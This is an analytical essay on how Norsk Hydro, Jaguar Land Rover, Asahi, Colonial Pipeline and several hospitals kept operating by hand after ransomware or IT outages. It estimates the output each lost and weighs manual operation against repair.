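In March 2019, ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key) cut off the 35,000 employees of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, from their network. The company came close to publishing daily output figures afterwards, which neither Maersk nor TNT Express had done after NotPetya. In autumn 2025, attackers hit two more large manufacturers. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) built no cars for five weeks, while the Japanese brewer Asahi was shipping beer again within three days, using telephones and fax machines.

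### Hydro's output, day by day

The encryption began just after midnight on 19 March, Oslo time. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that an employee in Hungary noticed it two hours later and followed a scripted procedure to take the whole company offline. By then the malware had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. Later that day, Hydro (2019) said several plants had stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems.

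The worst losses were in Extruded Solutions, the part of Hydro that pushes hot aluminium through shaped dies to make components such as window frames. Three of its four units, Extrusion Europe, Extrusion North America and Precision Tubing, made nearly all of its tonnage. The fourth, Building Systems, was much smaller and supplied the construction trade.

Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* put Extruded Solutions as a whole at about half its normal capacity, and the update of 22 March repeated the figure. In its updates of 26, 27 and 28 March and 1 and 5 April, Hydro reported Building Systems separately from the other three units.

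| Date in 2019 | Three larger units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | About 50% (all four units together) | No separate figure |
| 22 March | About 50% (all four units together) | No separate figure |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | "Approaching normal levels" | About 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 85% | About 60% |
| 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

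The change of definition matters little for the larger units. Building Systems shipped 77,000 tonnes to outside customers in 2018, according to Harbor Aluminum's *Extrusion production still down 50% at Hydro's Building Systems unit* (2019). Extruded Solutions sold 362,000 tonnes in the first quarter of 2018, so Building Systems accounted for only about 5% of its volume. If Building Systems made nothing on 21 March, the other three units must have been running at about 53% to produce an overall figure of 50%.

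### How much Hydro lost

These figures are complete enough to apply the lost-output sum from the fuel depot example. The calculation below covers the 18 days from 19 March to 5 April and counts each as a normal working day. It uses the midpoint of any range Hydro gave and fills gaps between dated figures with a straight-line increase.

Hydro published no percentage for 19 or 20 March, so the larger units are assumed to have run at 50%, the level they reached on 21 March. Building Systems is assumed to have produced nothing until 26 March, because the head of Extruded Solutions said on 27 March that the unit had been able to restart production only the day before.

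| Days | Three larger units | Normal-days lost | Building Systems | Normal-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 March | 50% each day | 2.00 | 0% each day | 4.00 |
| 23–25 March | 56%, 63%, 69% | 1.13 | 0% each day | 3.00 |
| 26 March | 75% | 0.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 27 March | 79% | 0.21 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 28 March | 82.5% | 0.18 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 29–31 March | 83%, 84%, 84% | 0.49 | 49%, 53%, 56% | 1.43 |
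| 1 April | 85% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 2–4 April | 86%, 88%, 89% | 0.38 | 64%, 68%, 71% | 0.98 |
| 5 April | 90% | 0.10 | 75% | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **4.9** | | **12.4** |

The larger units therefore lost about five days' worth of normal output in two and a half weeks, and Building Systems lost about twelve days' worth. The larger units lost two-fifths of their total in the first four days, while Building Systems lost nearly two-thirds of its total in the eight days before it restarted.

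The weakest assumption is about output on 19 and 20 March. Hydro said on 21 March that it had made progress by restarting some plants, so output was probably lower on the two days before. If the larger units made nothing on those days, their loss rises from 4.9 to 5.9 normal-days. Taking the bottom or top of every range Hydro published moves the total by only about 0.2. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 25* forecast an overall rate of 60% by that Monday, and using that figure instead of the straight line would add slightly less than 0.2. Both totals leave out any losses after 5 April, when neither group was yet back to normal.

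Sales figures offer a rough check on the calculation, which gives a combined loss up to the end of March of about 4.6 days of normal production, or 18,500 tonnes at the previous year's daily rate. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) shows that Extruded Solutions sold 29,000 tonnes less than in the same quarter of 2018, and that it had planned to sell somewhat less even before the attack. A loss of 18,500 tonnes from the attack is consistent with that drop, although sales are an imperfect guide to production because Hydro was also delivering from stock.

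### Running a factory from paper

The damage was worst at Cressona in Pennsylvania, Hydro's largest aluminium plant, according to BloombergQuint. A Hydro executive telephoned the plant's manager, Michael Hammer, at dinnertime on 18 March, around midnight in Oslo, and told him to print as much as possible before the servers went off. When Hammer reached the plant, workers were already unplugging computers, and there was a ransom note. The presses still worked, but workers had lost the software that listed customers' orders and showed which of Hydro's more than 50,000 dies to use.

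Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. Hammer set up old computers from a storeroom, bought most of the printers and paper in a local office-supply shop, and had each order printed for the press workers. The sales staff had no working computers, so they put on safety gear and carried the printouts to the factory floor.

At Magnor in Norway, pensioners who lived near the plant came back to help print and sort orders. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, said that some machines were so automated that nobody still employed had ever run them by hand. Other retired employees showed the staff how to do it. Molland thought newspapers went too far in saying that pensioners had saved Hydro, but he concluded that the company had removed "a few too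 many buttons" and should put some manual controls back.

Hydro's output figures are better evidence of what people can do by hand than Maersk's cargo volumes, which also reflected ships already at sea and systems that came back within days. Three weeks after the attack, Hydro had only four working PCs in the United States. By then its three larger units, including Extrusion North America, were averaging about 90% of normal output. Hydro has not published a figure for North America alone, but the American plants can't have lagged far behind without pulling down the average.

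### Why the smelters kept going

Hydro's bauxite, alumina and energy businesses ran normally throughout, and its smelters also ran normally, but with more manual work. Their controls did not depend directly on the group's office network. Norwegian emergency rules also required Hydro to keep its hydropower stations separate from that network, so the attack did not affect them.

Separation kept the equipment running, but the type of product mattered too. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its workers can carry on for some time without knowing who will buy it. The crew of an extrusion press needs the order to know what to make, because each shape is made for a particular customer. Hydro has not explained why Building Systems took longest. Perhaps a single construction order includes many different parts, all of which have to be right before the customer can use any.

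A rival extruder told the trade publication Argus that Hydro was still making billets, the metal cylinders that feed extrusion presses, but could not ship them without customers' order numbers and delivery addresses. Hydro said that most deliveries continued. The rival may have been describing only the first few days, or only some customers.

The sales manager at the extrusion plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders every Monday morning for a ring binder. With these printouts, the plant operated more or less as usual, according to Molland. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for discarded printouts with customer data.

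### Late invoices and tired staff

By 5 April, most of Hydro's plants were at or near normal output, but the company was still behind with billing, invoicing and financial reports. Accountants needed the records of every plant, many of which were now on paper, while a press crew needed only its current order. Banks had also refused to connect to Hydro's systems for fear of infection. At Cressona, Hammer asked suppliers to fax their payment details and forwarded them to the bank. In Brazil, where payday was two days away, the company copied the previous month's wages for 5,000 employees and removed those who had left. Its chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, judged the result about 90% accurate.

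Hydro postponed its full first-quarter results until 5 June, eleven weeks after the attack.

Keeping output up also took more effort than the percentages suggest. In Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12*, the chief financial officer, Eivind Kallevik, said that keeping production normal or nearly normal took "a lot of extra efforts" from the company's 35,000 employees. De Vliegher later described people working overtime and weekends and changing jobs without complaint, and said that an attack like this would be "lethal" for a company without such willing staff. The April 12 update also put Extruded Solutions' "value creation" at 85–90%, but this is a financial measure and can't be used as another week's output figure.

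Molland said most of the group had to manage without its normal systems for six to eight weeks. Hydro's manual operations did not collapse in that time, so the company could sustain them for at least that long. Some repairs took longer. When a reporter visited Magnor in September, its production line was running on Danish-language software copied from a sister plant in Denmark.

Hydro's *Report Q1 2019* (2019) estimated that the attack cost 300–350 million kroner in the first quarter, and Hydro's later summary of the attack put the total at around 800 million. More than half the cost therefore came after 31 March, when the larger units were already making at least 85% of their normal output. The company has not broken down the later costs, but they probably include the overtime and the cleaning or rebuilding of every PC and server.

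### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

JLR's production stopped on 1 September 2025, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), a BBC report reposted by a Maryland state security centre. JLR (2025) says it first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide. The complete stoppage lasted 37 days, until a phased restart began on 8 October, so the often-quoted five weeks is accurate for that period. Output was back to normal "only by mid-November", about eleven weeks after the attack, according to JLR (2026).

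During the stoppage, JLR did some office work by hand, such as paying suppliers' outstanding invoices. It restored billing before production, unlike Hydro, which had products to sell but struggled to bill for them. On 25 September, almost two weeks before any factory reopened, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) reported more capacity for processing invoices, a parts warehouse returning to full operation, and a working financial system for selling finished vehicles to dealers.

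One possible reason, suggested by the order of the restart, is that a car plant can't do much until the sites that supply it are working, and all the sites need the same plan for what to make next. As JLR (2025) announced, workers returned first to the engine and battery plants, the presses that stamp body panels, and the logistics centre that sends parts to factories around the world. Final assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull in England was to follow later that week.

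Rebuilding trust in the network also took employees' time. Palmer (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Ashish Shrestha, then JLR's security chief, wanted more than 30,000 staff to change their passwords in person.

JLR made nothing for 37 days, so it lost at least 37 days of normal production. If output then rose in a straight line from zero on 8 October to normal on 14 November, JLR lost the equivalent of another 19 days during the ramp-up, for a total of 56. Sales suggest a smaller lasting loss. JLR (2026) reported in April that it sold 307,900 vehicles to dealers in the year to March 2026, down 23.2%. In the last three months, when production was normal, sales were still down 14.5%, which the company attributed to other problems such as US tariffs and the retirement of old Jaguar models. If those problems cut the whole year's sales by 14.5%, the attack accounts for the remaining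 35,000 vehicles or so, about 37 days of sales. JLR probably sold some cars from stock during the stoppage and caught up on others afterwards. On either measure, the loss was several times that of Hydro's larger units.

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the JLR attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Most of this was lost manufacturing at JLR and its suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the centre assumed full production might not return until January 2026, based on how long JLR had taken to restart after the first Covid lockdown. JLR was back at full production in mid-November, so the actual cost may be towards the lower end of the range.

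A loose group of cybercriminals had taken credit for the attack, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reported in June that investigators now saw Russian involvement. In September, JLR's chief operating officer, Nigel Blenkinsop, told AFP that the company had recovered "very well" (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Un an après la cyberattaque, Jaguar Land Rover mise sur son Range*, 2026).

### Asahi, 2025

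Ransomware struck Asahi at about 7 a.m. on 29 September 2025. Four hours later, the company disconnected its network and isolated its main data centre, according to Asahi Group's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026). This contained the attack but cut staff off from the systems that handled orders and shipments across Japan. Most of Asahi's 30 Japanese plants then stopped. The attack had not directly affected the production systems, but Drinks Intel explains that there was little point in brewing beer while staff could not process orders or ship it.

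Staff began processing orders manually on 1 October, in person, by telephone and by fax. *Asahi Resumes Beer Supplies in Japan After Crippling Hack* (Matsuyama and Hasebe, 2025) reports that all six breweries restarted on 2 October and that shipments of the main beers resumed at the same time. Asahi therefore took about three days to reach its first manual output. It managed this partly by making only Super Dry, its best-selling beer, at first. It planned to add 16 other products from 15 October.

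Sources disagree on how much Asahi shipped by hand. The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025), a Bloomberg story from mid-November, quotes a spokesperson as saying that shipments were at 10% of normal. The company's sales figures, published a day later, showed October beer sales down by a little less than 10%. The sales figures are much more plausible, because the Bloomberg story also reported healthy stocks of Super Dry in the big convenience-store chains. Someone may have mistaken a 10% fall for a fall to 10%.

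Asahi's other businesses did worse that month. The October figures in the table come from *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments* (Mathieu, 2025) and *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025), and the quarterly figures come from Asahi Group's review. The table gives the quarterly shortfall in normal-days, taking "low 80%" as 82%.

| Asahi business in Japan | October sales, share of previous year | October–December revenue, share of previous year | Normal-days of revenue lost in the quarter | Items handled in December |
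|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | Over 90% | Low 80% | About 17 | 107 |
| Soft drinks | About 60% | Around 70% | About 28 | 350 |
| Food | Under 80% | Around 90% | About 9 | 944 |

Soft drinks and food recovered as the quarter went on, but beer got worse. Beer averaged 82% over the quarter despite a good October, so it must have fallen to around 78% in November and December. One possible reason is that December is normally Asahi's strongest month for beer. Clerks taking orders by telephone can take only a limited number a day, so they meet a smaller share of normal demand when it rises.

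Lost customers are another explanation. Rival brewers were replacing Asahi's taps and branded glasses in bars, which would make it harder for those bars to switch back. Kirin's October beer sales rose by as much as 19%, according to Claims Journal's *Asahi's Cyber Woes See Rivals Tap Further into Japan Beer Market* (2025). Electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December, about nine weeks after the attack, so the clerks were no longer limiting sales by January. Yet Best (2026) reports in *Asahi domestic beer sales remain under pressure* that January beer sales were still 11% below the previous year's. Lost customers probably explain part of that shortfall, along with a product range that Asahi was still expanding.

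Logistics took longer to recover than ordering. Deliveries remained slower than usual until February 2026, more than four months after the attack. Reuters' *Super Dry maker Asahi aims to restore logistics by February following cyberattack* (2025) had reported that target in November. The accounts took even longer, and on 27 February Asahi still could not give a date for its 2025 results, according to Food Business MEA's *Asahi delays 2025 results after cyberattack as Europe revenue falls*.

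### What fits on an order sheet

A wide product range slowed manual work at both Hydro and Asahi, but the size of the range is a poor predictor of how well a manufacturer copes without its systems. Jiji Press' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025) attributed the slower recovery in soft drinks to that business having several major products, while the brewery could concentrate on Super Dry. Yet Asahi's food business was handling 944 items in December and lost the least revenue over the quarter, perhaps because Asahi gave priority to essentials such as infant formula. Hydro reached 90% with 50,000 dies, while JLR had far fewer products and made none of them.

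Hydro and Asahi could both fill each order without coordinating it with every other order that day. A bar needs a certain number of kegs at a certain address, and an extrusion customer needs a certain shape, length and quantity. Either order fits on a sheet of paper. Customers also have their own copies of their orders, which is how Cressona rebuilt its order book by telephone.

A car order is different because many suppliers have to deliver parts in the right sequence. BasisPoint Insight's *Jaguar Land Rover to Restart UK Factories after Cyberattack Halt* (2025) puts the normal output of JLR's British factories at around 1,000 cars a day. If each car needed just 500 separately scheduled parts, clerks would have to track half a million parts a day. Autocar Professional's *JLR Begins Phased Restart After Major Cyber Incident* reports that the attack disrupted both production planning and communication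 with suppliers, so JLR had lost both the schedule and the means of sending it out. But JLR has not said whether it considered building cars by hand, and it may have kept the lines shut partly to avoid spreading the infection.

Paper copies also go out of date at different speeds. The attack on Hydro came in the early hours of a Tuesday, when the orders in Lichtervelde's binder were less than a day old. By Friday the binder would have lacked most of a week's new orders, though staff could have phoned customers to fill the gaps. A carmaker's printed parts schedule might be useless by the next shift.

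## Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, considered running its whole system by hand after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Its operations staff judged that repairing the computers would be quicker, so the company ran only a few lines manually and had the entire pipeline running again within a week. A federal regulator later accused the company of being unprepared for manual operation.

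Much of what outsiders know about that decision comes from Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, who testified on 8 June 2021. His testimony is in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's published record of the hearing.

### Six days in May

Colonial found the ransomware on its office computers early on Friday 7 May. The control room supervisor ordered a shutdown, and the company stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline and took its SCADA system offline. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had probably got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

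Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, had found no evidence that DarkSide had reached the pipeline's OT. Blount said that a one percent chance of the OT being compromised was reason enough to stop. Colonial could not have ruled out a compromise that morning, and Blount thought it probably took days to find out.

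Two days later, on 9 May, the first segments were running manually, all of them small lateral lines between terminals and delivery points. S&P Global quoted a company update from about 11 May saying that Line 4, which runs from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Woodbine, Maryland, was also under manual control, while the main lines were still offline.

Colonial Pipeline began restarting its whole system at about 5 p.m. on Wednesday 12 May, according to its *Media Statement Update* (2021). The company said in the following afternoon's *Media Statement Update* (2021) that it had restarted everything and was delivering to all its markets.

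Nobody at Colonial had done this before. Hurricanes had occasionally closed parts of the pipeline, but Blount said the whole system had never been down except for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium, when companies feared their computers would mishandle the date.

### Watching an idle pipeline

Much of the manual work that week went into monitoring the idle pipeline rather than delivering fuel. Colonial kept the line under pressure so that it could restart sooner. Without SCADA, staff had to check that pressure by reading gauges in the field, "the old-school way", as Blount put it.

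The company also did not know at first whether the ransomware was part of a wider attack that included physical sabotage. Crews drove more than 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage, and Colonial doubled its inspection flights. IHS Markit reported that more than 50 people were walking and driving over 5,000 miles of pipeline each day. At that rate, 29,000 miles would take almost six days, so the patrols probably continued throughout the shutdown.

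None of this counts as manual output, but it made the restart safer, since pumping fuel into a damaged pipe could have caused a spill. It also took up staff whom Colonial might have wanted at pumping stations.

### Nearly a million barrels

S&P Global (2021) reported early on 12 May that Colonial had delivered about 967,000 barrels since the shutdown. This manual operation was small compared with the pipeline's normal flow of about 2.5 million barrels a day. The company had moved in several days what it would usually have moved in a little over nine hours.

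The manual share depends on which days the calculation covers.

| Period | Normal volume, million barrels | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May, the first three days of manual running | 7.5 | 13% |
| 7–11 May, counted as five full days | 12.5 | 8% |
| Morning of 7 May to 5 p.m. on 12 May, about 5.5 days | 13.75 | 7% |

The 13% figure is the best available estimate of manual output. It assumes that Colonial delivered nothing before 9 May, and it averages over days when the company was still bringing lines into use, so output on 11 May may have been higher. Colonial published no daily figures. The restart may have come before manual output levelled off, in which case there is no levelling-off time to measure.

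The calculation for the last row assumes that Colonial delivered nothing more on 12 May. That can't be exactly right, but IHS Markit still gave the same total, 41 million gallons, when the full restart was under way. An extra 300,000 barrels would raise the share only from 7% to 9%.

On these figures, Colonial lost about 5.1 days' worth of normal output before the restart began. Hydro's three larger units lost about as many days' worth over two and a half weeks. Colonial's outage was much shorter, but the company delivered very little during it.

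Fuel supply, as well as staffing, limited manual operation. Colonial said that Line 4 could operate only for a limited time, "while existing inventory is available". With the main lines stopped, no new fuel was arriving from the refineries at Greensboro, which lies partway along the system. Once crews had pumped out the fuel already in storage, Line 4 would have had to stop regardless of staffing. Ukraine's electricity crews did not have this problem, because the transmission grid was still supplying the substations they switched back on.

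The laterals could also run only as long as existing stocks lasted. To keep delivering fuel for weeks, Colonial would have had to run the main lines by hand, a much larger job than opening a lateral between a tank and a nearby terminal.

The fuel Colonial did move may have been more useful than one would expect from the percentage, because the company gave priority to places that were short of fuel or had no other supply. It worked with the Department of Energy to identify them. A barrel is more useful at an airport with no other supplier than at a port where a tanker can unload.

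### What took longer than the restart

Fuel travels through the pipeline at 3 to 5 miles an hour, according to S&P Global (2021). At 4 miles an hour, a gallon takes more than ten days to cover 1,000 miles. A full pipeline can deliver as soon as the pumps start, because fuel entering at one end pushes fuel out at the other. But the first fuel to come out may not be the kind the local terminal has run out of. Colonial had taken in 2 million barrels from refineries to prepare for the restart, but still warned that supply would take several days to return to normal.

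S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline's customer communications system back online after experiencing problems* (2021) reported that several southern areas were still short of fuel on 18 May, five days after the pipeline had resumed normal operations. The system that shippers use to tell Colonial what they want to move was down for most of that day. The pipeline kept running, but shippers could not change their orders.

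Panic buying made the shortage worse. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel. The pipeline lost the equivalent of 5.1 days of normal operation. Because it supplied 45% of the East Coast's fuel, the loss equalled a little over two days of the region's consumption. Millions of drivers filling half-empty tanks in the same week can empty stations faster than a shortfall of that size would by itself.

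The office systems came back last. Blount testified a month after the attack that seven finance systems were only coming back that week. Colonial therefore took about six days to restore the systems it needed to move fuel, and at least a month to restore some of its accounting systems. Hydro's accounts were also late, but unlike Hydro, Colonial can't have had many paper records to enter, because it had moved so little fuel by hand.

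### Why Colonial chose repair

Hawley asked Blount whether Colonial could run the pipeline manually after an attack like this one, and whether it should be able to. Blount replied that the company had run small portions manually to relieve the shortage, and that he and the operations team had discussed running the whole system that way. The team told him that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker.

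He described these as the systems Colonial "needed in order to get the pipeline system up and operate it manually", which is ambiguous. He may have meant that repair was faster than manual running, or that even a manual restart of the whole pipeline would have required repairing some of the damaged systems first. The senators did not ask him to explain, and he did not estimate how long a systemwide manual start would have taken.

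Either way, the reasoning is easy to follow with the lost-output sum. Suppose that the computers will be back in R days, and that crews need T days to bring manual output up to a share m of normal. Expanding manual work then saves m × (R − T) normal-days. But if it takes people away from the repair and delays it by d days, the service runs for those extra days at m instead of at full output, which costs (1 − m) × d. The net saving is

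m × (R − T) − (1 − m) × d

and expansion is worthwhile only if this is above zero.

Colonial published no figures for this comparison, so the numbers here are invented. If a repair takes five days and crews need four days to reach 30% of normal output, they would run at 30% for one day and deliver 0.3 days' worth of normal output. If their work delayed the repair by more than about ten hours, total output would be lower than if the company had not sent them out. With a thirty-day repair, the same crews would deliver 7.8 days' worth of normal output, and sending them out would raise total output unless it delayed the repair by more than eleven days.

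An operator that expects its computers back within days has little reason to start a large manual operation that also takes days to build. It is better off running whatever it can start at once, as Colonial did with its laterals, and assigning everyone else to the repair. Ukraine's power companies chose manual operation because crews could close breakers within hours, while the control rooms needed more than two months to recover. Hydro's plants also had good reason to build up manual work, because they faced weeks without their normal systems.

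The calculation leaves out safety. A mistake by a tired crew on a main line could cause a spill, which would keep the line shut after the computers were back. Including even a small chance of a spill makes a short period of manual operation look worse.

The weak point in this reasoning is R, which nobody knows on the first day. Blount told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that it takes days to see what an attacker has damaged. Colonial had good backups, but Mandiant needed days to go through them. If they had been unusable, the repair might have taken weeks, and Colonial would have learned this only after losing most of a week it could have used to prepare to run the main lines by hand.

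Blount decided to negotiate with DarkSide on the evening of 7 May, before he knew how much of the network was affected. Colonial paid $4.4 million the next day for a tool to decrypt its files. Blount said he wanted every option for bringing the pipeline back quickly. The tool worked, though not perfectly. When senators asked how much it had helped in the first few days, Blount referred them to Mandiant. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid.

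Colonial's choice also depended on who was still working there. Blount said the people who had once run Colonial and other American infrastructure manually "are retiring or they are gone". Colonial still had the last of that generation, and he credited them with making it possible to run manually in May. If Colonial loses them without training others, it will need longer to start even the small lines by hand, and repair will look like the better choice in more emergencies.

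Blount's account is credible, but he was a chief executive defending his company's handling of a week in which drivers had fought in petrol queues. He was reporting his operations team's view a month later, after the successful restart. The outcome partly supports the decision, since the IT was ready within six days, but it doesn't show how long the alternative would have taken.

### The rule on manual operation

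On 5 May 2022, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator, sent Colonial a Notice of Probable Violation. Such a notice sets out alleged breaches and proposes penalties, which the company can contest. The law firm Vinson & Elkins examined the notice in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The proposed fines came to almost $1 million, including $846,300 for failing to prepare for manual operation.

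The federal rule on pipeline control rooms, 49 CFR 195.446(c)(3), requires operators to test and verify every year an internal communication plan that provides adequate means for operating the pipeline manually. Colonial had written in its own plan that it had no specific communication plan for manual operation. PHMSA alleged that Colonial had failed to test and verify such a plan at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey.

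A rule about communication helps prepare a pipeline for manual operation because crews at different stations have to coordinate. If a crew closes a valve while the pumps upstream are still running, pressure builds behind it and can damage the pipe. Normally a controller sees both places on one screen. Without SCADA, the people at each station can see only their own gauges, so they need to know whom to call, in what order to start and stop, and what to do if nobody answers. Closing a breaker in Ukraine also took a telephone call, but the breaker then stayed closed, whereas pipeline crews would have to keep talking for as long as the fuel was moving.

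PHMSA also wrote that Colonial's "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart had "created the potential for increased risks" to the pipeline, along with additional delays in restarting that worsened the fuel shortage. This wording leaves unclear whether the lack of a plan delayed the restart or only could have. In the passages Vinson & Elkins quoted, PHMSA did not say how long any delay lasted or identify a line that could have started sooner.

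### Objections to the case

Vinson & Elkins pointed out that the rule requires a communication plan but does not oblige anyone to run a complex pipeline without SCADA. The phrase "manual operation" appears only once in that part of the regulations, and the firm doubted that running such a pipeline by hand was clearly feasible. This is a fair reading of the text, but it does not refute the charge, because Colonial could have written and tested a communication plan without committing itself to running the main lines by hand.

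The firm also argued that the penalty could discourage companies from shutting down when an attacker might be able to take over their controls. This argument is weaker because an operator can shut down, disconnect SCADA, and then run some lines from local controls that the attacker can't reach, which is roughly what Colonial did.

Its suspicion that PHMSA was stretching a safety rule to deal with a fuel shortage is harder to dismiss. The attack caused no spill, and much of PHMSA's complaint about the delay concerned supply, although the agency's mandate covers the safe operation of pipelines.

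In response to the charge, Colonial denied that any delay had occurred. It said that procedures for manual operation have to fit the particular event, so a detailed plan written in advance would be of limited use. It argued that operating manually during real events counted as testing. It also cited official guidance that allowed an operator to plan only for a safe shutdown if it did not intend to keep running manually.

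Colonial couldn't rely on real events alone for practice. Hurricanes had given it some experience with parts of the pipeline down, but never with all of it, and a suitable emergency won't necessarily happen every year. The right response depends partly on the event, since staff would do different things after a flood than after a cyberattack. But they would need the same telephone numbers in both cases, and the stations would be in the same order along the pipe.

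The guidance is Colonial's best defence. If an operator may satisfy the rule on manual operation by planning to stop safely, it can comply without planning to deliver any fuel manually. A company that followed the regulator's guidance would have good reason to object when the regulator fined it for delivering too little fuel, though customers and senators might reasonably have assumed that the rule required more.

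It is harder to say whether a delay occurred, because Colonial and PHMSA could both have been partly right. Given the staff and procedures it had on 7 May, Colonial may well have been correct that repairing the IT was the fastest way back. But repair compared so well partly because nobody had rehearsed manual running, which usually takes too long to start in an emergency if the operator has never prepared for it. In the invented example above, crews needed four days to reach 30% and saved 0.3 normal-days. If practice had cut their preparation to one day, they would have saved 1.2.

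### The settlement

Colonial and PHMSA settled the case with a consent order in 2023. Colonial agreed to pay $948,400 for all the items in the notice and accepted a finding of violation without admitting it. Both sides agreed that the cyberattack had no bearing on the alleged non-compliance. The order also recorded that Colonial had tested communication plans for manual operation in all its control rooms in 2022.

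The statement about the attack makes sense legally. The rule required a test every year, so a company that had not done one was in breach whether or not it was attacked. The statement does not settle whether the missing plan slowed the recovery, which was the allegation that had drawn attention to the case. PHMSA did not have to prove a delay to collect the penalty.

The published figures put some limits on how much difference the missing plan could have made. If a tested plan had only let Colonial start the same small lines on 7 May instead of 9 May, two more days at 13% would have delivered about 640,000 barrels, or a quarter of a normal day's output, provided the tanks held enough fuel. If the plan had let crews run the main lines at half their normal rate from the morning of 9 May, they would have delivered about 4.4 million barrels by the restart, 3.4 million more than Colonial managed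 by hand. The difference is about 1.4 days of normal output, more than a quarter of the output the company lost.

Nobody has shown that crews could have run the main lines by hand at half the normal rate, or even more slowly. Colonial's 2022 tests covered communication plans, and staff can pass such a test without moving any fuel. Blount told the senators that the company would look at its ability to run the system by hand in future.

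## Hospitals after ransomware, 2020 to 2026

Unlike Colonial, which could leave fuel in its pipeline while technicians repaired the computers, a hospital has patients to treat and more arriving, so its staff must start working by hand at once, even if they are unprepared. American hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 kept about four-fifths of their usual volume in the first week, on average, and returned to normal volume within three weeks. But patients who were already in those hospitals when the attacks began became over a third more likely to die there. In Ireland, a single attack disabled the computers of the whole public health service, and restoring them took more than four months.

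### The first hours on paper

On 28 October 2020, Stephen Leffler, president of the University of Vermont Medical Center, noticed his email was down and went to his next meeting. When he came out, it was still down, and his staff told him they had also lost access to the internet and the electronic patient records. According to Report on Patient Privacy (2022), the IT team found definite signs of ransomware at around two in the afternoon. The team had taken the records system offline itself to protect it.

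Under a hospital's downtime procedures, doctors and nurses write their notes and drug orders on paper forms. Runners carry blood samples to the laboratory with handwritten requests and bring the results back. Staff talk by mobile phone or face to face. To keep the work manageable, managers cancel clinics and planned operations, and they may ask ambulance crews to take emergencies elsewhere (diversion). PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review of the attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), describes most of these measures.

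Care that needs only a clinician and paper can start almost at once. Irish hospitals kept their emergency care going, and the four maternity hospitals that used electronic records switched to paper charts. PwC concluded that the services best able to cope were arguably those that still relied on paper. Most chemotherapy in Ireland, for example, continued because the country had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors elsewhere who had lost their chemotherapy software had to reconstruct doses from memory. At one cancer service in the review, visits for drug infusions initially fell by 63% after an attack.

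Paper is much less help when the information needed was stored only on the computer. Staff at one Irish hospital could not see its appointments, so they did not know what to do with patients who arrived without their letter. A surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation. A list printed every evening would have prevented some of these problems, as the ring binder did at Hydro's Belgian plant.

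Laboratories have a different problem, the volume of samples. If a laboratory handles 5,000 samples a day and staff spend two minutes on each, copying in the request and writing out the result, the clerical work takes 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A hospital can do this for its urgent samples but probably not for all of them, and Irish hospitals cancelled some tests. Copying by hand also causes mistakes. In one study that Straw and colleagues reviewed, laboratory staff reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number.

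A hospital can lose laboratory services without being attacked itself. In 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

Hospital systems can also fail without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused failures around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* records disruption to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the total is of little use for estimating how many wards needed their paper forms.

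### Radiotherapy without its software

A radiotherapy machine aims beams at a tumour according to a plan that sets their shape and dose. Software loads the plan and counts the sessions, called fractions, that each patient has had. Staff can enter a simple rectangular beam by hand, but most modern plans are far too complex for that. Waiting is also dangerous, because some tumours regrow during a gap in treatment.

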